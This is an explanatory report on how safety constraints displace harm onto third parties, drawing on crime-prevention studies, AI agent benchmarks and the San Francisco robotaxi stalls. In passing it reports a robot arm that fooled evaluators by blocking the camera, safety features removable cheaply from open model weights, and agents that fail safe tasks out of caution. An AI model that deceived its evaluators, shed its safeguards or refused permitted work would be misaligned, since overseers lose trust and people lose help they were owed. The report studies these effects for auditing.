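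*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, estimates that every three Lojack devices in central cities prevent one car theft a year. Lojack owners and their insurers received less than 10% of the total benefit, because a hidden device doesn't make thieves avoid the car that carries it. The rest went to other car owners, a case of diffusion of benefits. The summary also reports that car theft in Boston had fallen by 50% since Lojack arrived, but crime was changing quickly in that period, and the figure doesn't separate Lojack's effect from other causes.

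Only about 2% of cars had Lojack five years after it entered a market, but the lecture slides suggest how so few devices could do this. If 3% of cars carry a tracker, an illegal workshop that dismantles 50 stolen cars a year has a 78% chance (1 − 0.97^50) of receiving at least one tracked car, and the signal can lead police to the workshop. NBER reports that Lojack had led to the break-up of 53 such workshops in Los Angeles.

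Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, studied the Mexican programme. Ford began fitting Lojack to new cars of selected models in Jalisco in 2001 and in three more states in 2002. Its dealers advertised which models had the device. Gonzalez-Navarro used insurers' theft reports for 1999 to 2004 and compared each group of cars with its own earlier record, allowing for trends in each state. He avoided using the other states as a control group because thieves might have moved there.

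Theft risk for the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 thefts a year. In states without the programme, the risk for the same models rose by 52%, or about 22 thefts a year, so the displacement rate is about 0.18. The increase was concentrated in states whose capitals were within 320 kilometres of a participating state's capital, where the risk rose by 156%. Gonzalez-Navarro attributes the pattern to the trade in stolen parts. A dealer who wants parts for a particular Ford model can't use a different model, but can buy the same one from a thief in the next state.

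The displacement rate of 0.18 covers only the models in the programme. For other models, Gonzalez-Navarro estimated 298 fewer thefts a year in participating states (standard error 236) and 42 more elsewhere (standard error 49). Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, but both are so imprecise that the true change in either place could be larger than the 22 thefts he did detect. The full displacement rate could therefore be well above 0.18, or negative if owners of other models also benefited.

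The contrast between the two countries fits Shavell's theory, though they differed in more than the visibility of the trackers. But in Mexico, owners had to pay about $100 a year to keep the recovery service after the first year, and only 60% did. Thieves could no longer know whether a car in its second year would be tracked, yet its theft risk was still 44% lower, compared with 51% lower in the first year. Uncertainty about tracking seems to have deterred thieves nearly as well as certainty, unless they didn't know that owners could let the service lapse.

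Displacement was larger in the case of bank guards. *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement* (Maheshri and Mastrobuoni, 2019) uses records of robberies and security measures at Italian banks from 2000 to 2009. Hiring a uniformed guard to stand outside a branch cut that branch's risk of robbery by 35% to 40%. Increased robberies at nearby banks without guards offset over half of this reduction, but robberies didn't increase at nearby banks with guards. Diversion can also be to another time. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni mention evidence that oil pollution in the North Sea moved from day to night after planes began to watch for spills. But they also note that surveys of crime prevention mostly find little displacement, so these cases show only that diversion can be large.

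#### Diversion of AI misuse

A chatbot's refusal is visible, like iron bars on a window. The user sees it at once and can try another system, including less guarded ones. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) pointed out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that anyone with a copy of a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could largely remove its safety features for a few hundred dollars.

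There is much less evidence that people who misuse AI move in this way than there is for car thieves. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that AI rules push harm from regulated to unregulated domains and from centralised to decentralised systems, but offers no data. Incident records are of limited help. Li and colleagues, for example, did not record whether the offender had first tried a system that refused.

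Harm is displaced only if it moves to a new victim, which may not happen when an offender switches systems. Suppose a voice generator refuses to imitate a company's finance director, and the fraudster uses another generator to defraud the same company. The refusal has failed to prevent the harm but has not displaced it. Now suppose a bank installs software that detects cloned voices on its telephone lines, and fraudsters target a smaller bank's customers instead. The software has shifted harm from the first bank's customers to the second's. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the victim changed, as well as whether the offender changed tools.

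Diversion happens only if offenders can tell which targets are protected and can reach another target that is about as rewarding. When it happens, harm rises among the closest unprotected substitutes once offenders learn of the constraint. In Mexico, those substitutes were the same Ford models in neighbouring states. For the bank, they would be customers of other banks that lack the detector. If the unprotected also become safer, as unprotected American car owners did, the constraint is deterring offenders in general.

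### Less care by the people protected

A person who feels safer may take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Some of the extra risk can fall on third parties. For example, a driver with better brakes may drive faster to arrive sooner, but pedestrians then face a faster car.

The best-known study of the idea is Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). From the late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts and other safety equipment. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without it. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to data from before the rules, projected it forward and concluded that regulation had not reduced road deaths. His national data suggested that the rules had saved some people in cars but caused more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. If total deaths did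 not change and all the additional deaths were among pedestrians, the displacement rate in deaths was about 1. However, his comparison of states did not show the same shift to pedestrians.

In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no significant evidence of risk compensation, which would mean that wearing seat belts made people drive less carefully. They had data on actual seat belt use in each US state. Because people may buckle up more when the roads get more dangerous, Cohen and Einav used the seat belt laws to isolate the effect of the belts. Wearing belts reduced traffic deaths overall, though by less than the government's road safety agency had estimated.

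Cohen and Einav's result is probably the more reliable of the two. Peltzman's baseline was a projection, so anything else that made the roads more dangerous after the mid-1960s would have looked like an effect of the rules. Cohen and Einav compared states that adopted laws at different times. But an effect that isn't statistically significant may still exist, and a result about seat belts may not hold for other kinds of protection. An auditor should check for risk compensation but not assume that it will cancel the benefit of a constraint.

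This could also happen with an AI system such as the delivery robot. Before the halt rule, customers unloaded quickly because the robot might move. Once they know it will stay put, they may leave the lid open while they carry the bags inside. If unloading takes three minutes instead of two, the robot blocks the pavement for 50% longer, even though the company has not changed the rule or the software. The extra injuries among pedestrians would be displacement, because without the rule customers would have hurried.

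People may also take less care because they believe in protection that doesn't exist. Guest and colleagues warn that work on AI safety can create a false sense of security among the people who decide whether to deploy a system. They give the example of a robot arm trained to grasp objects, which learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that human evaluators believed it had succeeded. A driver can judge the brakes correctly and still choose to go faster, so risk compensation doesn't require such a mistake. But when the protection is illusory, outsiders bear the extra risk and nobody benefits.

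This route requires that the protected people know about the constraint and have something to gain from being less careful. The first sign is a change in their behavior, such as longer unloading times, which should begin when they learn of the constraint and may appear well before anyone is injured. If a company installs the halt rule in March but doesn't tell customers until June, any extra injuries between March and June probably come from the blocked pavement. A further rise after June, together with slower unloading, would suggest that customers have become less careful.

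### Wider use

A constraint that makes a system safer for its buyers also makes the system easier to sell. If each use puts outsiders at some risk, their total risk rises as use increases.

Guest and colleagues describe an extreme form of this, which they call the dangerous valley. A developer considers its own gains and losses when deciding whether to deploy an AI system, but an accident would also harm other people. If the system is very unsafe, the developer holds it back because it would lose too much in an accident. If the system is very safe, deploying it harms almost nobody. Between these extremes is a range where deployment benefits the developer but is a net loss for society. A safety improvement that moves a very unsafe system only into this range leaves outsiders worse off than if the system had stayed too unsafe to deploy.

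In an invented example, the developer gains 10 from deployment. An accident would cost the developer 50 and everyone else 150.

| Chance of an accident | Developer's expected loss | Others' expected loss | Does the developer deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 45 | No |
| 15% | 7.5 | 22.5 | Yes |
| 2% | 1 | 3 | Yes |

At 30%, the developer would lose more than it gained, so it doesn't deploy and the losses in that row never occur. At 15%, it deploys, and the total expected loss of 30 exceeds the gain of 10. At 2%, the total expected loss is only 4, so deployment is worth it for society as well. With these figures, the valley runs from 5%, where the total expected loss equals the gain, to 20%, where the developer's own expected loss equals the gain. If customers also benefited from the system, the lower edge would move up, narrowing the valley.

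Guest and colleagues present this as an argument and offer no data on how often it happens. They focus mainly on large-scale accidents and misuse, and assume the developer has a reasonably accurate idea of the risk. The argument also applies to anyone else who influences the decision, such as a regulator who permits a system because of its record with users. They call the developer's willingness to accept the remaining risk a form of risk compensation. It is still useful for an audit to separate wider use from carelessness, because more users can mean more harm even if each one is as careful as before.

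In the table, a safer system is safer for everyone each time someone uses it, but a constraint that protects only buyers may not make each use safer for other people. With the halt rule, customer injuries fell from 60 to 20 a year and pedestrian injuries rose from 15 to 25. Suppose grocery shops had limited their orders because of the crushed hands, and the better safety record persuades them to order twice as many robots. If injuries rise in proportion, there will be 40 customer injuries and 50 pedestrian injuries a year. Compared with the original 60 and 15, that is 20 fewer customer injuries and 35 more pedestrian injuries. The displacement rate rises from 0.25 to 1.75, and total injuries reach 90 a year, up from 75 before the rule.

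The additional injuries count as displacement only if the rule caused the fleet to grow, so the auditor has to find out why it grew, perhaps by asking the shops. The auditor should also subtract any injuries that the robots prevent. If the new robots replace delivery vans that also hit pedestrians, the true increase is less than 35.

Costs shift by this route only if the constraint reduces a risk that had kept buyers away and harm to outsiders grows with use. The second condition is often plausible for generative AI, since most of the incidents that Li and colleagues examined harmed people who had not used the system, though their study does not show that any constraint increased use. When costs shift this way, harm to outsiders stays about the same per delivery, per mile or per conversation while the total rises. A safety report that gives only the rate per mile can't show this, so an auditor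 also needs the total, and evidence that sales grew most among buyers who had previously objected to the risk.

### Comparing the routes

One constraint can shift costs in several ways at once. The halt rule could hurt pedestrians by blocking the pavement, by letting customers unload more slowly and by helping the company sell more robots. To separate these effects, an auditor could compare narrow and wide pavements, time the unloading and count the deliveries. Before collecting any data, the auditor should write down which signs to expect and what result would show that the prediction was wrong.

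| Route | How the cost moves | What it needs | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | The constraint uses up something outsiders also need | The resource is scarce, and outsiders have an unreserved share to lose | Outsiders' share falls, most of all where the resource is scarcest |
| Diversion | A person who means harm picks another victim | The offender can recognise protected targets and reach a similar one without protection | Harm rises among the closest unprotected substitutes |
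| Less care | Protected people take risks that also endanger others | They know about the protection and gain from relaxing | Their behaviour changes once they learn of the constraint |
| Wider use | A system that is safer for buyers spreads, and outsiders meet it more often | The risk to buyers had limited sales, and harm to outsiders grows with use | Total harm rises with use while harm per use stays about the same |

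## Measuring whether harm has moved

Once an auditor has predicted which outsiders a constraint will hurt, and by what route, the next job is to check the prediction against data:

1. Before release, write down the outsider group, the expected route and the result that would count against the prediction.
2. Choose an outcome to observe among the outsiders themselves, not through users' feedback.
3. Choose a design that supplies a baseline.
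4. Compute the change for the outsiders and for the protected party, with a margin of error for each.
5. Look for known errors, such as harm too rare for the data to show or a change in how people report it.

Writing the prediction down first guards against false alarms. If a constraint has affected nobody and an auditor tests 20 unrelated outsider groups at the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one will appear affected. A written prediction also stops a company that finds more injured pedestrians from deciding afterwards that it only meant to study cyclists.

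Three designs cover most situations:

| Design | What the auditor compares | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test | The same scenarios with and without the constraint | The system can run in simulation |
| Area comparison | The protected group, its neighbours and a distant control group, before and after | The constraint is already in force in one place |
| Coverage trial | Places where different shares of people have the constraint | The company controls a gradual release |

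### Choosing an outcome

User ratings are the easiest outcome to use because companies already collect them, but they can improve while outsiders become worse off, so satisfied users aren't evidence that outsiders are fine. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to affirm whatever they had done or not to do so. People who talked to the affirming version were 10% less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologising, yet they rated its answers 9% higher. The experiment measured intentions rather than actual apologies, and the researchers didn't ask the other person in the conflict how things turned out.

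User feedback also shapes the models themselves, and non-users contribute nothing to it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were built around one user but came to involve other people. They point out that training on human preferences commonly reduces feedback to a single score instead of representing several people with different aims.

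For the delivery robot's halt rule, a good outcome to measure would be the number of pedestrians treated in hospital after an encounter with a robot. Star ratings from customers would probably rise once the robots stopped crushing customers' hands, even if more pedestrians were hurt.

The result can also depend on how the auditor scores harm. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) tests agents that deal with more than one party and uses language models to judge how harmful their replies are. One training method cut the harm score from 47.8 to 39.2 with one judge but only from 42.6 to 41.4 with another, and only the larger drop was statistically significant. Records that need no judge, such as hospital admissions or server logs, avoid this problem.

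### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor runs each scenario twice, changing nothing but the constraint, and scores what happens to the outsider. Suppose 1,000 scenarios give these results:

| Outcome for the outsider | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Worse with the constraint | 60 |
| Better with the constraint | 30 |
| No difference | 910 |

If the constraint had no tendency either way, the 90 scenarios that changed should split roughly evenly, with about 45 on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from that. With b for the number of worse outcomes and c for the number of better ones, the statistic is

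(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (60 − 30)² ÷ 90 = 10

Chance alone would produce a statistic at least this large about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002), so the constraint probably hurts outsiders in these scenarios.

The formula leaves out the 910 unchanged scenarios, so the statistic can't show how large the shift is. Here the net increase is 30 in 1,000, or 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 4.9. If 60 outcomes were worse and 30 better out of 100,000 scenarios, the p-value would be the same, but the net increase would be only 0.03 points. A small test can also miss a real shift. If 6 outcomes were worse and 3 better, the ratio would be the same, but the statistic would be 1 and p about 0.32.

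To get a displacement rate, the auditor also has to score the protected party in the same runs. If the user is better off in 140 scenarios and worse off in 20, the net gain is 120, and the displacement rate is 30 ÷ 120 = 0.25. The calculation assumes that a bad outcome for the user is about as serious as one for the outsider.

The percentages apply only to the test scenarios. An auditor who deliberately writes scenarios in which the interests of users and outsiders conflict will find more displacement than occurs in everyday use, and should weight each type of scenario by how often it comes up in practice.

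A paired test also holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. It can show that a halted robot blocks a pedestrian's way, but not that customers have started to unload more slowly, that fraudsters have moved to another bank or that shops have ordered more robots. Detecting those changes requires data from outside the simulation.

#### What agent benchmarks measure

Several recent benchmarks for AI agents come close to this design. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong et al., 2026) tests agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. In each of its 600 scenarios, the person at risk is outside the conversation. In one, the agent has to book a spa session for a woman called Mei. One page shows that she is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and another shows that the session is in a 40 °C hot tub. Each scenario has variants that differ in one place. Mei's include one with a safe 32 °C tub and one in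 which the user's instruction mentions the danger. The server's log records which booking the agent confirmed.

Zhou and colleagues first tested open-weight and other flagship general-purpose models, which made the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs when the danger appeared only on screen, and in 1.1% to 22.0% when the user stated it. A group of proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5.5, made the harmful booking in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of the five configurations completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the safe tasks. Failing to complete safe tasks can also hurt outsiders. An agent that never finishes the booking keeps Mei out of the hot tub, but it also leaves her without a session that would have been safe.

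*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had nine language models drive tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocks the route, the model can drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually uses a small amount. A program counts the animals killed. With a briefing that listed morality among the things the team would be scored on, five of the six reasoning models killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without it, all six killed more than 84%.

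Neither SEAM nor HarvestBench measures whether a constraint that protects the user shifts harm onto third parties. The variants in SEAM change what the agent reads, and the moral briefing in HarvestBench benefits the animals, who are the third parties. To measure the shift, researchers would have to add a constraint that protects the user, such as a rule against damaging the tractor, and check whether more animals died.

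Another comparison by Brazilek and colleagues shows how to measure whether harm has moved. When they added four bullet points about how the tractor works to the moral briefing, Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate rose from 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 4% to 39%. Adding neutral text of the same length made no difference, so the content caused the increase, not the length of the prompt. An auditor could replace the bullet points with a protective rule and keep the neutral block as a control.

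In HarvestBench, a model that spares an animal often meets it again later in the shift, so the sparing models had 24 to 30 encounters per shift and the others had 5 or 6. Because these repeated encounters are not independent, Brazilek and colleagues treated each whole shift as one observation. An auditor who generates 1,000 scenarios from 50 templates has the same problem, and the effective sample size may be closer to 50.

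Brazilek and colleagues also excluded Claude Opus 5, because a content filter left 26.5% of its encounters without an answer. That makes sense in a study of models' choices, but an audit of the filter should keep those runs, because when the filter blocks an answer, the animal's survival depends on what the tractor does by default.

Other benchmarks define harm in ways that can omit third parties. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts changes to stored data as collateral damage if the user didn't authorise them. If a user authorises an agent to cancel a colleague's room booking, the colleague's loss doesn't count. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) collects cases in which coding agents cause harm while completing ordinary tasks. About half (51.3%) involve deleting, wiping or truncating data, and 23.3% involve loosening permissions. These categories describe what happened to files and settings but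 not who was harmed.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) measures the user's loss, but its design would also work for measuring losses to outsiders. Lia and Dipta run each task in a clean environment, then with one hazard at a time, such as an email that contradicts the user, and finally with all the hazards together. If a type of failure appears only in the final run, they attribute it to an interaction between hazards. An auditor could switch on a system's constraints in the same way, since two rules that are harmless separately may hurt outsiders in combination.

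Not every study has a clean run to use as a baseline. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* has no matched test with a single party, so when an agent behaves cautiously, the results can't fully separate the effect of having several parties present from the general caution that safety training produces.

### Target, neighbouring and control areas

When a constraint is already in force, the auditor can't rerun the past without it, but can compare groups that it affected differently. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced a measure for this, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It uses counts of harm from three areas, before (0) and after (1) the change:

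WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A is the target area, B is the neighbouring area where displaced harm would probably go, and C is a control area beyond the reach of any displacement. The areas don't have to be places on a map. Take the bank with software that detects cloned voices, and suppose fraud against its customers falls from 100 cases a year to 60. At similar banks without the software, fraud rises from 50 cases to 60. In a comparable country where these fraudsters don't operate, it stays at 1,000. Then

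WDQ = (0.06 − 0.05) ÷ (0.06 − 0.10) = 0.01 ÷ −0.04 = −0.25

A negative value points to displacement and a positive value to diffusion of benefits. Here, harm equal to a quarter of the first bank's gain moved to the other banks. A value below −1 would mean that the other banks lost more than the first bank gained.

Multiplying the top and bottom of the formula by C₁ makes it easier to interpret:

WDQ = (B₁ − B₀ × C₁/C₀) ÷ (A₁ − A₀ × C₁/C₀)

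The term B₀ × C₁/C₀ is the harm the neighbours would have suffered if they had followed the same trend as the control area. The WDQ is therefore the displacement rate with its sign reversed, using the control area to supply the baseline. This makes the result very sensitive to the choice of control. The fraud figures for the banks are the same in every row below:

| Control area, before → after | Expected at the first bank | Expected at the other banks | WDQ |
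|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 → 800 | 80 | 40 | −1 |
| 1,000 → 1,000 | 100 | 50 | −0.25 |
| 1,000 → 1,200 | 120 | 60 | 0 |

If fraud was falling everywhere else, the other banks should have had only 40 cases, and the software moved as much harm as it prevented. If fraud was rising, they would have had 60 cases anyway, and the software moved no harm. If some of the displaced fraud reaches the control area, the auditor will mistake it for a general trend and underestimate the displacement.

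If harm rises relative to the control in both the target and the neighbouring area, the quotient's numerator and denominator are both positive, and the result wrongly suggests a diffusion of benefits. An auditor should therefore calculate the quotient only when the target area has improved relative to the control. The quotient also ignores chance. If cases occur independently, the difference between counts of 50 and 60 has a standard error of about 10.5 (√(50 + 60)), so the ten extra cases could easily be random variation.

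*Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing* (Cahill, 2011) applied the measure to five public housing sites being redeveloped in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C. To see how far any effect spread, Cahill drew two rings around each site, one out to 1,000 feet and the other from 1,000 to 2,000 feet, and used similar housing projects as controls. The results pointed consistently to diffusion of benefits in Washington but were mixed in Milwaukee, where some quotients indicated displacement. Cahill stresses that the quotient is descriptive. Bowers and Johnson designed it to detect possible displacement, not to measure its absolute size. It is probably best used as a quick check to help an auditor decide whether a more careful study is worth the money.

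#### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or less rewarding to commit. They found 102 evaluations, with 574 observations, that allowed some check for displacement or diffusion of benefits. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%, so at least 47% showed neither. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the sizes of the effects, spatial displacement tended to be smaller than the benefit in the target area.

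According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, readers should use these percentages as a general guide. Two reviewers recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and one evaluation could supply several observations.

A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covers 43 studies of interventions in areas larger than crime hot spots and similarly concludes that displacement was not common.

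For AI, the biggest limitation is that crime researchers have mostly checked whether crime moved to nearby places. Only 14% of Guerette and Bowers's observations concerned a switch to other targets, and 5% of the studies looked at a switch to other times. A fraudster who moves from one bank's customers to another's has switched targets without changing location. The reviews therefore provide little evidence about how often harm moves between people online.

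### Varying the share of people covered

Technology companies often test a change by giving it to a random half of their users. This test overstates the benefit if the change moves harm onto the other half. Suppose a phone company gives a scam filter to half of its customers, and scammers respond by calling the rest more often.

| Customers | Scam victims per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Everyone, before the filter | 10 |
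| Customers with the filter | 6 |
| Customers without the filter | 12 |

Comparing the two halves gives a benefit of 6 victims per 1,000 (12 − 6), but the filter helped the people who had it by only 4 (10 − 6). The other 2 are extra victims among people without the filter, which the comparison counts as a benefit. Across all customers, the number of victims per 1,000 falls by 1, from 10 to 9. To measure these effects, the company needs a baseline, and the safest way to get one is to have some places where nobody gets the filter.

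Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, included such places in a trial of job-search help in France. The programme paid private agencies to counsel graduates under 30 who had been out of stable work for at least six months. The worry was that counselled graduates would take jobs that would otherwise have gone to others.

The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly decided which area would offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers. They then randomly chose who in each area would receive an offer. Some people without an offer therefore had local rivals who might have been getting help, while others were in areas where nobody was.

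Among people who were out of work at the start, those offered the programme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job after eight months than others in the same areas. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have reported this as the benefit. But the people in those areas who were not offered the programme were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas without it. The gain from an offer was therefore about 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero. By 12 months, the advantage over others in the same areas had also disappeared.

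The design explains how the programme could look useful but achieve so little. Only 35% of those with an offer enrolled. J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France* points out that those who didn't enrol faced stronger competition without getting help. It also reports that the loss among people without an offer reached 7.7 points in the most competitive job markets. This fits the shared-resource route, in which outsiders lose most where the resource is scarcest.

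The evidence for displacement is weaker than it appears from these figures. The loss of 2.1 points was significant only at the 10% level. If displacement caused the loss, it should have grown as more people received offers, but Crépon and colleagues could not detect this. They suspect the trial lacked statistical power. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers, so raising the share of them who received offers from 25% to 75% raised the share among all young job seekers by less than 10 points. However, the researchers had no data on job seekers who weren't eligible, and some displacement probably fell on them.

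The protected party's gain in these results is too uncertain to support a displacement rate. In an area where half of the eligible people received offers, the rate would be 2.1 ÷ 0.4, or about 5. But the true gain could easily be zero or negative rather than 0.4 points, and a small change in it would alter the rate greatly. When the gain is this uncertain, an auditor should report the two changes without the rate.

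The robot company could run a similar trial by randomly assigning each town to have the halt rule switched on for none, half or all of the robots there. It would then count injured pedestrians in each town. Randomising individual robots within a town wouldn't work as well, because the same pedestrian would meet robots with and without the rule.

The areas being compared must be separate enough that harm doesn't move between them. In France, only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to relocate for it, so most displacement probably stayed local. Scammers can phone any town, so the phone company would learn little from comparing towns. It might learn more by comparing groups of customers targeted by different scammers, if it can identify such groups.

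### Rare harms

A test that finds no harm only puts an upper limit on the risk. If the true rate of harm per exposure is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent exposures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest rate reasonably compatible with the data. If 3,000 deliveries pass without an injured pedestrian, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a company making a million deliveries a year would injure about 1,000 pedestrians.

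Detecting a change in a rare harm takes even more data. The halt rule raised pedestrian injuries from 15 to 25 a year. With one year of data before the rule and one year after, a difference at least this large would appear about 15% of the time if the rule had no effect. With two years of data before and two after, the totals would be 30 and 50, and that probability falls to about 3%. The drop in customer injuries from 60 to 20 is obvious within the first year.

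A company could therefore report truthfully that its rule greatly reduced injuries to customers and caused no statistically significant increase among pedestrians. Readers would learn more from the 95% confidence interval for the increase, which runs from about 2 fewer injuries to 22 more, so the displacement rate could be zero or above 0.5. "Not significant" here mostly means the company hasn't collected enough data.

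If waiting two years is unacceptable, the auditor can count something more common than injuries, such as pedestrians stepping into the road to get past a robot. This count is useful only if such events lead to injuries, so the auditor should first check that streets with more of them also have more injuries.

### Harm that appears late or far away

The French researchers surveyed people after 8, 12, 16 and 20 months. The eight-month survey alone would not have shown that the advantage of receiving an offer was temporary. In Milwaukee, Cahill found that the reductions in crime grew over time. An auditor can't assume that an early effect will last, and should choose the follow-up dates before seeing any results.

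Those dates depend partly on how the harm is expected to move. A blocked pavement affects pedestrians on the first day, but shops may take a year to order more robots. Monitoring that ends after three months could miss the growth of the fleet.

Harm that has moved farther away is harder to detect, because a wider search includes more unrelated harm. Ten extra injuries would stand out in a neighbourhood that normally has 10 a year. In a city with 2,500 a year, the count varies by about 50 from year to year through chance alone, so ten more would not be noticeable. Looking at the most likely substitutes usually works better than searching everywhere. Gonzalez-Navarro could detect a rise in Mexican car thefts partly because he knew which models thieves would want.

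Paz argues that harm displaced by AI rules often crosses institutional boundaries and so escapes ordinary monitoring. In the bank example, the first bank sees its fraud fall, while the others see a small rise and have no reason to connect it with their competitor's new software. Only someone with figures from all the banks, such as a regulator, could calculate the WDQ.

### Changes in reporting

The number of reported injuries depends on how many people are injured and what share of them report it. Suppose robots injure 100 pedestrians a year and 20% report it. The company then puts a phone number on each robot, and the share rises to 30%. Reports rise from 20 to 30 a year, although no more people are being hurt. If the company added the phone number in the same month as the halt rule, the rule would seem to have caused the increase.

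Official records have similar problems. The Milwaukee police changed their data system in early 2005, and Cahill had to estimate the missing figures for the last three months of 2004. In France, a young person who left the unemployment register might have found a job or simply given up looking, so Crépon and colleagues had to rely on surveys. Even the register's list of job seekers was out of date. In the trial, 45% of people told the researchers they had already been working, at least part-time, when the trial assigned them to a group.

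An auditor can check whether a rise in reports reflects more harm by counting severe and minor injuries separately. People nearly always go to hospital with a broken leg, whatever the robot company does, but they are more likely to report a bruise when reporting is easy. If reports of bruises double while broken legs stay the same, the change is probably in reporting. The auditor can also look at a group the constraint couldn't have affected. If reports about robots rise just as fast in towns without the halt rule, the rule is unlikely to be the reason.

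A constraint can also destroy the evidence of its effects. If a company protects its users' privacy by deleting conversations after a day, it may no longer be able to tell whether a user planned to hurt someone with the chatbot's help. Recorded harm to outsiders would then fall even if actual harm did not. Before such a rule takes effect, the auditor should find a source of evidence that the rule won't erase, such as police or hospital records.

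## Driverless cars that stop when unsure

A driverless car that stops when unsure protects the people inside and anyone it might have hit, but it blocks part of the road until it moves again. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused many robotaxis to stop at about the same time, and some blocked firefighters, buses and an ambulance. City and company records show who was affected, but they are not good enough to calculate a displacement rate.

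### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, operated about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution".

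This constraint makes the car stand still when its software isn't confident about a dark traffic signal. It protects the riders and everyone in the junction whom the car might hit. The third parties are the people stuck behind the car and any patient waiting for an ambulance stuck there too.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that requests far exceeded the usual volume from about 5 p.m. Answers slowed, and some cars stayed where they were. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it.

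The 1,593 stops include ordinary traffic jams, so dividing them by 7,000 doesn't give the share of dark signals at which a car got stuck. A summary of a March 2026 hearing of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, written by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Only 829 were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once. The figures also don't show how long the cars blocked traffic, which Waymo declined to disclose at the hearing.

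### Delays to emergency vehicles

The best account of the delays is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments. Fire department records identify three incidents:

- At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic so that more units could get in.
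- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo on its way. Staff called the company at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo fully blocked a street near another fire and held up a unit on its way there. A dispatcher who called the company was still on hold at 5:53 p.m., 21 minutes after the city first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. Another unit had already reached the fire.

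The filing gives no outcome for the ambulance's patient, so the delay is well documented but any injury from it is not.

SFMTA also counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stationary Waymo blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold.

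The previous Saturday is a poor baseline because the lights were working then. The power cut itself caused gridlock and raised emergency calls by about 40%, and SFMTA acknowledges that these effects are hard to separate from those of the cars. It also believes that staff left some incidents unrecorded because they were busy with emergencies. The fire department's three incidents are stronger evidence because a particular car was in the way each time, though gridlock might have delayed the ambulance for some of those 40 minutes even without the car.

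Waymo and the city disagree about when the trouble began and how often first responders moved cars. Waymo says its cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours and that it knows of two cars that first responders moved. According to SFMTA, firefighters met the car at the substation at about 2:20 p.m., dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m., and first responders moved cars in at least four incidents.

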